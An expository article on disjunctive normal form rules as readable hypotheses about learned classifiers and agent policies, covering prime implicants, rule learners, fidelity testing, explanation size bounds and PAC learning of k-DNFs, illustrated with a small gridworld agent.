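# Rules in disjunctive normal form as readable hypotheses about learned classifiers and policies

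## What a DNF rule is and why it can be inspected

A rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a yes-or-no rule made up of one or more lists of conditions. The answer is yes when every condition in at least one list holds, and no otherwise. For example, "Admit anyone who has a ticket and an ID, or who works here" is a DNF rule. Logicians and circuit designers used DNF decades before anyone applied it to machine learning. Researchers now use DNF rules to make decisions directly and to write down guesses about how another system, such as a neural network or a human annotator, makes them.

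### A small example

Take an invented agent that moves around a grid containing lava and a goal square. Three *predicates*, meaning yes-or-no statements about its situation, are enough here:

- L: lava is directly ahead
- S: the square to the left is safe
- G: the goal lies to the left

A *literal* is a predicate or its negation, so L and NOT L are both literals. A *term* joins literals with AND. A DNF, or *rule set*, joins terms with OR. Suppose the rule for turning left is

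(L AND S) OR (NOT L AND G)

With lava ahead, turn left if the square there is safe. With no lava ahead, turn left if the goal is that way. Three predicates allow eight situations:

| L: lava ahead | S: left safe | G: goal left | True term | Turn left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none | no |
| no | no | yes | NOT L AND G | yes |
| no | yes | no | none | no |
| no | yes | yes | NOT L AND G | yes |
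| yes | no | no | none | no |
| yes | no | yes | none | no |
| yes | yes | no | L AND S | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | L AND S | yes |

Two measures of size have confusingly similar names. A *k-DNF* has at most k literals in each term, while a *k-term DNF* has at most k terms of any length. The turning rule is both a 2-DNF and a 2-term DNF.

*Conjunctive normal form* (CNF) is an AND of ORs rather than an OR of ANDs. In CNF, the turning rule is (NOT L OR S) AND (L OR G). Swapping the ANDs and ORs in a DNF and negating each literal gives the negation of the DNF, written in CNF.

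An *implicant* of a function is a term that guarantees a yes whenever it is true. It is *prime* if dropping any one of its literals would lose that guarantee. L AND S AND G is an implicant of the turning rule but not prime, because L AND S is already enough. The prime implicants are L AND S, NOT L AND G, and S AND G. The third is less obvious, but it is an implicant because the agent turns left whenever the left square is safe and the goal lies that way, whether or not there is lava ahead.

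### From circuits to examples

The philosopher W. V. Quine defined prime implicants in this sense while looking for a practical way to shorten formulas. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, Quine (1952) proved that any simplest DNF for a function consists entirely of its prime implicants. They can be found by writing each yes row of the truth table as a full-length term and repeatedly merging terms that differ only in the sign of one letter. The terms that never take part in a merge are the prime implicants, and the simplest selection of them that covers every yes row gives the simplest DNF. For the turning rule, four full-length terms merge into three prime implicants. Only NOT L AND G covers the row with no lava, an unsafe left square and the goal on the left, and only L AND S covers the row with lava, a safe left square and the goal elsewhere. Those two terms also cover the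 remaining yes rows, so S AND G is unnecessary.

Claude Shannon had already matched logical formulas to electrical circuits, so a shorter formula could mean a cheaper circuit. Edward McCluskey extended Quine's method in *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (1956), with telephone exchanges and digital computers in mind. When an input combination never occurs in a given circuit, the designer usually assigns it whichever output makes the circuit simpler.

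Rule learning grew out of the same problem. Michalski (1969) wrote *On the Quasi-Minimal Solution of the General Covering Problem* for switching-circuit engineers, and the resulting algorithm, AQ, was later used to learn rules from examples. AQ picks one positive example and searches for terms that cover it and no negative example. It keeps the best such term, sets aside the positives that the term covers, and repeats the search from another positive example. This closely resembles circuit minimisation, except that a circuit designer has the whole truth table and can fill any blanks either way, while a learner has only the rows that appear in the data. The learned formula also assigns outputs to the missing rows, which have correct answers that nobody has checked, so those outputs may be wrong.

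### Several classes, several actions

A two-class classifier needs only one DNF, with "no" as the default answer. With more classes the usual approach is one DNF per class. A *policy*, which maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions, gets one DNF per action in the same way:

- left: (L AND S) OR (NOT L AND G)
- right: L AND NOT S
- forward: NOT L AND NOT G

Exactly one of these rules is true in each of the eight states, but only because the example was built that way. Shortening the forward rule to NOT L would make both "left" and "forward" fire whenever the path ahead is clear and the goal is on the left. Lengthening the right rule to L AND NOT S AND NOT G would leave the agent with no action when it faces lava with an unsafe square and the goal on its left.

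Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, call this requirement logical mutual exclusivity, meaning that exactly one of the N action rules must be true. They point out that the original neural network built in DNF form does not guarantee this. For a policy that chooses at random, the action probabilities must instead sum to one.

Rule learners have mostly allowed cases that match several rules or none, and added fallbacks to decide them. AQ15, a descendant of AQ that Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) tested on medical data in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, sorts each new case into SINGLE, MULTIPLE or NO-MATCH. For MULTIPLE it favours the class whose matching terms covered the most training examples, and for NO-MATCH it chooses the class that fits most closely. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, more simply use the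 most common class if no rule fires and the rule with the best training score if several do. Across their datasets, these fallbacks decided between 14% and 22% of cases. They call that infrequent, but it means that someone reading only the if-then rules would not know what the classifier does for up to about a fifth of inputs.

Putting the rules in order removes both conflicts and gaps. A *decision list*, which Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced, is a sequence of terms with an answer attached to each. The earliest true term decides, and the last entry is always true. Any DNF becomes a decision list if each term gets the answer yes and the final entry gets no. Here is another list for the turning rule:

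if L AND S, yes; else if L, no; else if G, yes; else no.

The entry for G applies only when G AND NOT L holds, because an earlier entry applies whenever there is lava ahead, though on its own it looks like a plain instruction to turn towards the goal. In a medical example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, a rule that diagnoses diabetes from weight and age applies only to patients who matched neither of two earlier rules, one about lung cancer and one about depression, even though weight and age appear sufficient when the rule is read alone. Clark and Niblett (1989) had already described this trade-off in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*. Unordered rules need an extra mechanism to resolve conflicts, while an ordered rule depends on every rule above it.

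A *decision tree* tests one predicate at a time and branches on the result. For the turning rule, it could test L first, then S if there is lava and G if there isn't. Each path to a yes leaf becomes one term of a DNF. Two such terms can never be true together, because their paths take opposite branches at some predicate. Every term must include the root predicate or its negation, so this tree can't represent S AND G as a reason for a left turn.

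### Explaining a yes, and explaining a no

When a DNF returns yes, the term that fired is the explanation. If there is lava ahead and the left square is safe, the answer is yes whatever the value of G. A reader can also examine any term on its own, because each is a general statement that the answer is yes whenever its conditions hold, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

Suppose someone proposes the turning rule as a description of a trained agent, and the agent then goes forward when there is no lava ahead, the square on its left is unsafe, and the goal is beyond that square. This state is a counterexample to NOT L AND G but has no bearing on L AND S, so only the faulty term needs to change. Adding S to it gives (L AND S) OR (NOT L AND S AND G), which simplifies to (L AND S) OR (S AND G). A neural network cannot be repaired in a comparable way by changing a single weight,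 because that change can shift the output on almost every input.

Edits to a DNF also have a predictable direction. Deleting a term can only turn a yes into a no, and deleting a literal from a term can only turn a no into a yes. Michalski and colleagues deleted all but the one term per class that covered the most examples, and left unmatched cases to the closest-fit procedure. For diseases of the lymphatic system, the rule set shrank from 12 terms to 4 and accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. For breast cancer recurrence, it shrank from 41 terms to 2 and accuracy again rose slightly. For locating primary tumours, a problem with 22 classes, accuracy fell from 39% to 29%. Many of the terms in a learned rule set may therefore be unnecessary, but someone has to test this before removing them.

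A no is harder to explain than a yes because the explanation has to cite at least one false literal from every term. That is easy with two terms and tedious with forty, though one false literal may serve for many terms. Negating the rule and multiplying out the brackets is a systematic way to find the reasons for a no. For the turning rule, (NOT L OR NOT S) AND (L OR NOT G) gives four products. NOT L AND L is a contradiction, and NOT S AND NOT G is redundant because the other two products cover it. This leaves (L AND NOT S) OR (NOT L AND NOT G), so a single term with two literals can explain each no.

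This is not always so simple, because the number of products can grow very fast with the number of terms. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) shows that every decision has an explanation of at most k literals if and only if both the function and its complement can be written as k-DNFs. A decision tree of depth k always meets this condition, because the paths to its "no" leaves form a k-DNF for the complement. For an arbitrary k-DNF, some negative decisions may have no explanation that short, which is a problem in practice because the people who receive them tend to want an explanation most.

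Even the explanation of a yes is less firm than it looks. Quine gave a function of three letters with two equally simple DNFs. It returns yes when p, q and r do not all have the same value, and its shortest forms are

(p AND NOT q) OR (q AND NOT r) OR (r AND NOT p)

(q AND NOT p) OR (r AND NOT q) OR (p AND NOT r)

The two formulas give the same output on every input. When p is true and the others are false, the upper formula's reason is "p and not q", and the lower formula's is "p and not r". Both reasons are sufficient, and the function's behaviour gives no basis for choosing between them.

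A rule is only as clear as its predicates. One of the rules printed in *Interpretable Decision Sets* includes the condition "BMI ≥ 0.3". BMI has evidently been rescaled, so a doctor could not apply the condition without the conversion.

### The rule set as a hypothesis

All of this applies whether or not the rule set is used to make decisions, but the consequences of an error differ. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*, use a short DNF as the classifier. The rule set is then by definition a complete account of what the classifier does, and a bad term is a flaw in the decision procedure. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) instead fit small decision sets to the outputs of an existing black-box model, the *source model*. A bad term there misdescribes the source model but doesn't change its decisions.

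The two uses need different scores. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a model agrees with the correct labels. *Fidelity* is the share on which the rule set agrees with the source model. Take 100 yes-or-no cases of which the source model gets 80 right, and two rule sets that each disagree with it on 10:

| Where the 10 disagreements fall | Fidelity | Accuracy of the rule set |
|---|---|---|
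| on cases the source model got wrong | 90% | 90% |
| on cases the source model got right | 90% | 70% |

A result close to the bad case occurs in real data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. Because the task was to predict a number, the scores were R², the share of variation accounted for. The linear model scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs, while a linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. The 0.92 is the relevant score if the linear model is used as a hypothesis about the network, and the 0.67 is relevant if it is meant to replace the network.

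Testing such a hypothesis starts with fidelity on held-out inputs, which are inputs not used to fit the rules. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, traces this kind of comparison back to 1995. For a single rule, the natural version is precision, which is how often the source model returns yes on inputs where the term is true. Precision should be read alongside the term's *coverage*, the share of inputs on which the term is true, because a term that is true on only three inputs has hardly been tested.

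Raw agreement can overstate how well a rule matches its source model. If the model returns yes 95% of the time, the empty rule "always yes" has a fidelity of 95%. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so that rule scores zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for any rule proposed as an account of a model. Averaged over 49 datasets, kappa must reach 0.8, the rule's probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or better, and the two accuracies must lie within three percentage points of each other. The rule must also still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model that the rule names.

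Most people testing a rule set cannot change the source model's internals, but they can edit its inputs. Suppose the left square was safe in every recorded state with lava ahead. The terms L (lava ahead) and L AND S (lava ahead and left square safe) would then fit the record equally well. Making the left square unsafe in one of those states and running the agent again would show which term better predicts its behavior.

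Two models can agree more closely on answers than on the reasons for them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted sentences one at a time and recorded how much each deletion shifted the answer. For the median pair of models, the R² was 0.72 between their answers and 0.45 between their responses to deletions. Part of this gap comes from easy agreement on answers when questions with different correct answers are pooled. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the R² between answers fell from 0.66 to 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by correct answer. The study did not test rule sets, but a DNF fitted only to a model's answers could also match those answers without matching the model's reasons.

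Held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the fitting data, so they can't show how well a rule holds elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language-model-style networks on tasks such as balancing parentheses, then simplified them by clustering and dimension reduction. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on inputs that called for systematic generalisation, where either version could fail while the other succeeded. Eshbaugh found a similar drop with house prices. A linear imitation fitted on the middle 80% of incomes matched the network at about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth, but at only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. A tester therefore has to sample each region where the rule is supposed to hold. With a DNF, an obvious way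 to do this is to build inputs that make a chosen term true and see what the source model does with them.

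## What a short DNF can and cannot express

When a rule set fails these tests, either a better short DNF exists or the source model computes something that no short DNF can match. If the model's answer depends only on the chosen predicates, some DNF matches it exactly, though it may be long. Joining the full-length terms for all the yes rows of the truth table, the starting point of Quine's method, gives such a DNF. With n predicates, a DNF needs at most 2^n terms of at most n literals, as O'Donnell (2021) notes in a textbook on Boolean functions.

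A DNF over n predicates never needs more than 2^(n−1) terms, half the number of rows in the truth table. The rows can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the last predicate, and each pair needs at most one term. If both rows in a pair are yes rows, one term without the last predicate covers them, and if only one is, one full-length term covers it. The maximum is therefore 512 terms for 10 predicates and 524,288 for 20.

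Most functions need a DNF with a very large number of terms. Each of 20 predicates can appear in a term plain, negated or not at all, so there are 3^20 possible terms and at most 3^(20s) different DNFs with s terms. There are 2^(2^20) functions of 20 predicates, and DNFs with fewer than about 33,000 terms can express only a tiny fraction of them. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, quote a sharper result for large n: the shortest DNF for a random function of n predicates has roughly 1 to 1.55 times 2^n/(log n × log log n) terms. So only functions with some pattern have a short DNF, and even some very simple patterns don't have one.

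### Parity, majority and weighted sums

Parity returns yes when an odd number of predicates are true. A stairway light with several switches works this way, since flipping any switch turns it on or off. If a term in a DNF for parity left out a predicate, then flipping that predicate on an input that makes the term true would leave the term true. The DNF would still return yes, although the correct answer would now be no. Every term must therefore mention all n predicates, which makes it true on exactly one input. Parity returns yes on 2^(n−1) inputs, so it needs 2^(n−1) terms of n literals each, the most that any function can need. Blais and Tan trace this result to Lupanov in 1961.

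DNF needs many terms for functions such as parity because it has only two levels, an OR of ANDs. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) call DNF and CNF flat, and compare them with nested formulas, where ANDs and ORs can alternate to any depth and share parts. They draw parity on four variables as a nested diagram with 30 connecting lines. The eight-term DNF, drawn the same way, has 40. Extending both patterns to 20 variables gives 222 lines for the nested diagram and about 11 million for the DNF. However, Darwiche and Marquis consider the most powerful nested languages unsuitable for people to read directly.

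Majority on 2k−1 predicates returns yes when at least k of them are true. For any choice of k predicates, there is an input where only those k are true. The correct answer is yes, so some term of the DNF must be true on that input. The term's unnegated predicates must all come from the chosen k, because the others are false. The term must also contain all k. If it left one out, making that predicate false would keep the term true with only k−1 predicates true, when the correct answer is no. Each choice of k predicates therefore needs its own term, and one term per choice is enough.

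| Predicates | Terms for parity | Literals in each | Terms for majority | Literals in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 11 | 462 | 6 |
| 21 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 352,716 | 11 |

A function is *monotone* if making a predicate true never changes its output from yes to no. Majority is monotone, and no monotone function on the same number of predicates needs more terms than majority does, by a theorem that Blais and Tan credit to Quine.

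Majority is also a *linear threshold function*, meaning that it gives each predicate a weight, adds up the weights of the true ones, and returns yes if the total passes a threshold. Units in neural networks often work in much this way, which makes them awkward to translate into DNF, since even a majority vote over 21 predicates needs a DNF longer than a person would read. A single AND or a single OR is a threshold function too, but (a AND b) OR (c AND d) is not. If it were, a and b together would pass the threshold, and so would c and d, so the four weights would add up to more than twice the threshold. But a and c together must not pass, and nor must b and d, so the four weights would also have to add up to at most twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

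### Reasons for a refusal

Suppose an agent brakes if any of four alarms goes off, and each alarm requires four conditions that no other alarm uses. The braking rule then has four terms of four literals. The agent does not brake when every alarm lacks at least one of its conditions, and there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways to pick one missing condition per alarm.

A DNF for not braking needs 256 terms, one for each way to choose one condition from each of the four alarms. When exactly one condition is missing from each alarm, restoring any of the four would set off an alarm. A term that guarantees no braking must therefore require all four to be missing, so it can't cover any other situation of this kind. In general, the complement of a DNF with k terms of k literals each and no shared predicates needs k^k terms. For k = 5, the original has 5 terms and its complement needs 3,125.

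Most of this growth comes from writing both rules in DNF. In CNF, the no-braking rule has only four clauses, one for each alarm, and each clause lists the conditions that might be missing. The reader can take in the whole rule, but no single clause is enough to explain a case of not braking, because all four must hold. Since negating a CNF rule gives a DNF rule, software that learns one form can also produce the other. *MLIC* (Malioutov and Meel, 2018) describes a system that learns CNF rules and obtains a DNF by swapping the yes and no labels and negating the learned rule.

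In the braking example, four literals are still enough to explain any one case of inaction, but the number needed grows with the number of alarms. With 20 alarms of three conditions each, explaining one case can take 20 literals, and the complete DNF for inaction has 3^20 terms, or about 3.5 billion.

Asking what would have changed a decision is often easier than asking what guarantees it. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish an *abductive* explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, from a *contrastive* one, a minimal set of features that could change it. Their example is (x1 AND x2) OR x3, with x1 true and the other two false, so the formula is false. The only abductive explanation is that x2 and x3 are both false. The two contrastive explanations are x2 alone and x3 alone. Each abductive explanation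 is a minimal set that shares a feature with every contrastive one, and vice versa, so a full list of either kind determines the other.

A contrastive explanation of a DNF's no is easy to find, because making the false literals in any one term true changes the answer to yes. A k-DNF therefore never requires more than k changes, even when it has many terms. Justifying why the agent with 20 alarms did not brake might take 20 literals, but making it brake would take at most three changes. Ignatiev and colleagues also define a version that states what must stay the same. In their example, making x2 true while x1 stays true guarantees a yes whatever happens to x3. Contrastive explanations suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to do next, but they are less useful to an auditor checking whether the refusal rested on permissible grounds, because a possible remedy is not a sufficient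 reason for the refusal. The difference is greatest for parity, where flipping one value always changes the answer but guaranteeing the answer takes all n values.

### Short explanations for every decision

Cooper and colleagues call a classifier interpretable if the function and its complement are both k-DNFs. This condition is necessary for short explanations because joining the explanations of all the yes decisions with OR gives a k-DNF for the function, and joining those of the no decisions gives one for the complement. The smallest k that meets the condition is the function's *certificate complexity*. It is 2 for the turning rule, 4 for the braking rule, 6 for majority on 11 predicates, and n for parity on n predicates.

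Their main theorem is that such a function never needs more than k^k terms, however many predicates are available. In the proof, a yes term and a no term can never both be true, so they must contradict each other on some predicate. Any no term has at most k literals, and every yes term contradicts at least one of them, so at least 1/k of the yes terms share a literal. If we assume this literal is true, we can repeat the argument with a no term that is still possible. (If none remains, the assumed literals already force a yes, and only one prime implicant can contain them.) After k rounds, at least 1/k^k of the yes terms share k literals. Terms have at most k literals and no two are identical, so only one term can contain all k, which means there are at most k^k yes terms in total.

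The no-braking rule reaches this bound exactly, so no smaller bound holds in general. A classifier with three-literal explanations needs at most 54 distinct explanations to cover all its positive and negative decisions. For four literals the limit is 512, and for six it is 93,312. Majority on 11 predicates is "interpretable" in only one of the two senses, because six votes explain any decision but the whole rule has 462 terms.

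Decision trees of depth k meet the same standard, but so do some classifiers that need deeper trees. Majority on 2k−1 predicates is one example. It needs a tree of depth 2k−1, because alternating yes and no votes leave the result undecided until the last predicate is tested. The rule (a AND b) OR (c AND d) has certificate complexity 2 but needs a tree of depth 4, and a rule with k terms of k literals can require depth k². An advantage of trees is that one of depth k can use up to 2^k−1 different predicates.

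Cooper and colleagues looked for another family that a program could learn, and defined *nested k-DNFs*. The literals are arranged in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each term takes a run of literals from the left end of one or more rows, with at most k literals in total. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the allowed terms include a AND b, a AND c, and c AND d, but not b AND d. The leftmost false literal from each row that has one is enough to explain a no, because any term that contains a later false literal from that row also contains the leftmost one. The explanation therefore has at most k literals.

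Any k-DNF with at most k terms is nested, because each term can have its own row. Any function of k predicates is also nested. Majority is not nested when k is 3 or more, and a nested k-DNF can use at most k² different literals. Cooper and colleagues also prove that nested k-DNFs express more functions than depth-k trees when k is at least 4 and the number of predicates lies between k² and 2^(2^(k−1)/k − 1). That range is empty until k = 7, where it runs from 49 to 282 predicates, so the theorem doesn't cover the values of k they tested, which were 2 to 6.

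The tests compared nested k-DNFs with trees grown by CART, a standard tree learner, on 11 public datasets. The learning program fills the grid row by row with literals that are common in the yes class and rare in the no class, then selects terms and prunes them. Because the nested form treats yes and no differently, the experimenters ran the program once for each class. The table shows some results for k = 6.

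| Dataset | Tree accuracy | Nested, yes class | Nested, no class | Leaves in tree | Terms, yes class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 99.0% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 27.2 | 2.6 |
| COMPAS | 67.0% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 51.4 | 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 77.4% | 79.6% | 77.0% | 43.4 | 5.8 |
| Lymph | 84.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| Monks-1 | 83.3% | 91.2% | 80.5% | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 92.3% | 77.6% | 79.4% | 33.8 | 15.0 |

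At k = 3, the better of the two nested versions beat the tree on six datasets, lost on three and tied on two. At k = 6, it won on five, lost on five and tied on one. These counts favor the nested form because the better version was chosen after seeing the test scores. Cooper and colleagues' word "comparable" therefore seems right for small k but too favorable to the nested form at k = 6. The difference in size is also smaller than it looks, because a tree's leaves cover both classes while the terms cover only one.

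The tic-tac-toe dataset labels each final board by whether X has won. A plain DNF expresses this exactly, with one three-literal term for each of the eight winning lines. The 15-point loss therefore comes from the nesting restriction or the search, not from a limit of DNF.

### Allowing some errors

A DNF may be much shorter if it is allowed to be wrong on a few inputs. In this literature, a DNF approximates a function with error ε if the two disagree on at most a fraction ε of all 2^n inputs.

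Long terms are the easiest to cut, because a term with w literals is true on only one input in 2^w. Removing every term longer than log2(s/ε) literals from a rule set with s terms changes its output on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. With 100 terms and a 1% error allowance, this removes every term with 14 or more literals.

A DNF whose terms are all short may still have a huge number of them. Gopalan, Meka and Reingold (2012), in *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm*, proved that many of these terms are also dispensable. If no term has more than w literals, the DNF has an approximation with error ε and only (w log(1/ε))^O(w) terms, however many predicates there are. They conjectured a better bound, and Lovett, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions*, proved an even better one, (2 + log(1/ε)/w)^O(w). They keep the rules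 that random inputs reach most often and delete the rest. When ε is at least 2^(−w), the bound simplifies to 2^O(w), which is the best possible apart from the constant hidden by the O. That constant is unspecified, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many terms a particular rule set could lose.

An exact DNF for majority over n voters needs about 2^n/√n terms, but an approximate one needs far fewer. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) showed in *Approximation by DNF* that 2^O(√n) terms are enough for any fixed error below one half, and that this is optimal up to the constant in the exponent. Quadrupling the number of voters roughly quadruples the exponent for the exact rule but only doubles it for the approximate one.

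A random construction shows roughly why this works. It uses about 2^w terms, each requiring yes votes from w randomly chosen voters, where w is a large enough multiple of √n. If yes leads by a margin of order √n, many terms are true on average. If it trails by the same margin, the average number of true terms is far below one. Most errors therefore fall on near ties, which make up a small share of all inputs if the margin is a small enough multiple of √n. O'Donnell and Wimmer also constructed a monotone function that needs 2^Ω(n/log n) terms even when 1% error is allowed, so allowing errors does not help every monotone function as much as it helps majority.

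Parity gains less from approximation. One rule for deciding whether an odd number of 20 predicates are true splits them into two halves and returns yes if either half contains an even number of true predicates. When the total is odd, exactly one half is even, so the rule is correct. When the total is even, the rule is wrong if both halves are even, which happens half the time. The rule needs 1,024 terms of 10 literals just to reduce the error from 50%, the error of "always yes", to 25%. Blais and Tan generalised the construction to n predicates and error ε, using 2^((1−2ε)n) terms, so an error of 12.5% on 20 predicates takes 32,768 terms of 15 literals. They also proved that no approximation with error ε can have all its terms shorter than (1−2ε)n literals.

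Allowing some error shortens a DNF least when the function has no pattern. Blais and Tan showed that, at any fixed error, a DNF with O(2^n/log n) terms can approximate any function of n variables, while almost every function needs on the order of 2^n/n terms. *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) proves matching upper and lower bounds of order 2^n/n for the related case of CNFs that err in only one direction.

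The proofs about parity rely on *average sensitivity*, which someone studying a source model could estimate before fitting any rules. It is the number of predicates whose flip would change the function's answer, averaged over all inputs. When a term of w literals is true, only flips of those w literals can change the answer from yes to no, so short terms keep sensitivity low. Blais and Tan's bound implies that a function that returns yes on half its inputs, with average sensitivity I, needs at least 2^(I−1) terms. If a balanced model of 20 predicates has an average sensitivity of 10, no DNF with fewer than 512 terms can match it exactly. Low average sensitivity does not guarantee a short DNF. Majority on 21 predicates has an average sensitivity of 3.7, which gives a lower bound of only seven terms.

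All these results weight every combination of predicates equally, but real inputs are rarely distributed that way. A term listing 16 routine safety checks is true on one random input in 65,536, but in a well-run plant it may be true nearly every day. A practitioner should therefore measure a term's coverage on the inputs that matter before deleting it for being long. Correlations between predicates can also make a shorter DNF possible, because the formula doesn't need to be correct on impossible combinations.

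Another option is to keep the model unchanged and approximate the explanation. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) notes that exact explanations are often too large to be practical, and describes recent work that looks for a few features sufficient to determine the decision with high probability. In majority on 21 predicates, a guaranteed yes requires 11 yes votes, but seven known yes votes already produce a yes in 97% of the possible combinations of the other 14. In parity, knowing 20 of the 21 values still leaves both answers equally likely.

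Koriche and Bounia look for a single small set of features that works well on average across all inputs. Such a set shows which features matter, but not which of their values lead to a yes, so it could narrow the search for a DNF, but it could not replace one.

### What better predicates can repair

These limits all assume a fixed set of predicates. Adding a predicate can make a rule much shorter, but the rule won't show how that predicate is computed. In the extreme case, the predicate "the source model returns yes" gives a one-literal DNF with perfect fidelity and no explanatory value.

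Of the things a short DNF cannot express, counts are the easiest to add. "At least 11 of these 21 signs are present" replaces 352,716 terms with one literal, and most readers will understand it. Exact counts benefit even more, because "exactly 3 of 10 alarms" otherwise needs 120 terms that each mention all ten alarms. Weighing evidence of unequal strength requires a score with a cut-off, such as "risk score at least 7". Scores have a greater drawback than counts, because when the rule gives a wrong answer, readers can no longer use the counterexample to identify one faulty term with a few visible conditions. Any of the weights or the cut-off could be at fault.

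A DNF can use numerical inputs only through predicates. Malioutov and Meel compare each numerical feature with ten thresholds, taken from its percentiles, and create two predicates per threshold, one for values at or above it and one for values below. They say that such coarse thresholds typically reduce accuracy little or not at all. But 30 numerical features then produce 600 predicates and almost 36 million ways to choose three of them, which makes good terms harder to find.

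Thresholds on single features also handle comparisons between features badly. To express "income exceeds debt", a DNF can include a term "income is at least t and debt is below t" for each threshold t, but it misses cases where both amounts fall between the same two neighbouring thresholds. A predicate that compares income with debt directly covers these cases, if someone thinks to include it.

A DNF also has no memory. It maps the present state to an answer, so it can't distinguish an agent that picked up a key ten steps ago from one that never did, unless the state records the difference. Adding the last ten steps to the input multiplies the number of predicates by about ten and still misses a key picked up eleven steps ago. A flag that means "has picked up the key" solves this with one predicate, but a separate rule has to update the flag, and the reader has to understand that rule too.

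Sometimes this is an excellent bargain. To track whether someone has pressed a button an odd number of times, a two-term DNF applied at every step is enough:

(flag AND NOT pressed) OR (NOT flag AND pressed)

Over 20 steps this replaces 524,288 terms, but the reader must follow a process through time and can't check the answer from a single row of a truth table.

Relations between objects cause a similar expansion. Suppose there are five keys and six rooms, and the agent should search if any key is in its room. With a separate predicate for each object's location, the rule needs 30 terms, one for each pairing of a key with a room, and a sixth key would add six more. The predicate "some key is in the agent's room" replaces these terms with one literal that works for any number of keys, although it doesn't identify the key. Chains of relations are harder to express, because a rule for "the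 goal is reachable through open doors" needs a term for every route without a detour. A single predicate for it has to run a path search, which the reader must then trust or inspect.

Predicates help least with probabilities, because a DNF outputs only yes or no. If a policy turns left half the time when lava is ahead, its rule for turning left can be written as L AND C, where L means that lava is ahead and C means that a fair coin came up heads. Three coins allow any probability that is a multiple of one eighth. But nobody can observe the coin, so no single action can refute the term, and testing it means comparing frequencies over many similar states. Attaching a probability to each term is more natural, but then one true term no longer determines the output, and another rule is needed to combine the probabilities when several terms are true at once.

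## How hard a DNF is to learn from examples or queries

Even when a function has a short DNF, a learner still has to find it. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for success at this task, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A program receives random inputs, each labeled with a hidden rule's answer, and outputs a rule of its own. The output is approximately correct if it disagrees with the hidden rule on at most a small fraction ε of inputs from the same source. "Probably" means that the program may fail with a small probability δ, since it may draw an unlucky sample. The program must succeed for any source of inputs, and its running time may grow only polynomially with the number of predicates. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys four decades of results on which kinds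 of rule are learnable in this sense.

### Learning a k-DNF by elimination

For k-DNFs, a method from Valiant's original paper works:

1. List every possible term with at most k literals.
2. Start with the OR of all of them, which returns yes on every input.
3. For each example whose answer is no, delete every term that is true on it.
4. Output the OR of the terms that remain.

With k = 2, the three predicates in the grid example's turning rule, (L AND S) OR (NOT L AND G), give 19 terms of at most two literals, counting the empty term, which is always true. The "no" state with no lava, an unsafe left square and no goal on the left eliminates seven of them. Each of the other three "no" states eliminates three more. The remaining terms, L AND S, NOT L AND G, and S AND G, are exactly the rule's prime implicants, although the rule doesn't need S AND G.

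The algorithm never deletes a term of the hidden rule, because those terms are false on every "no" example. The rule it outputs therefore returns yes whenever the hidden rule does, so it can err only by returning yes when the hidden rule returns no.

To see how many examples are enough, take a candidate rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It matches m random examples with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With H candidate rules in total, the chance that any bad one matches all m examples is below H × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

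m = (1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ)).

With 20 predicates and k = 3, there are 1 + 40 + 760 + 9,120 = 9,921 candidate terms. Any subset of them could be the output, so H is 2^9,921 and ln H is about 6,877. Setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives about 137,600 examples, or 13% of all possible inputs.

In practice, far fewer examples are usually enough. The formula counts every set of candidate terms, and nearly all of those sets contain thousands of terms. If the hidden rule has at most five terms, H is at most 9,921^5, and 980 examples are enough for any five-term rule that fits them all. Finding such a rule may take a long search. A faster method, similar to AQ, may produce a longer rule. It repeatedly picks the term that is true on the most remaining "yes" examples and on no "no" examples. At least one of the five hidden terms is true on a fifth or more of the remaining "yes" examples, so each pick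 removes at least a fifth of them. With 7,600 examples, this takes at most 41 picks, and by the same formula, that many examples are enough for a 41-term rule.

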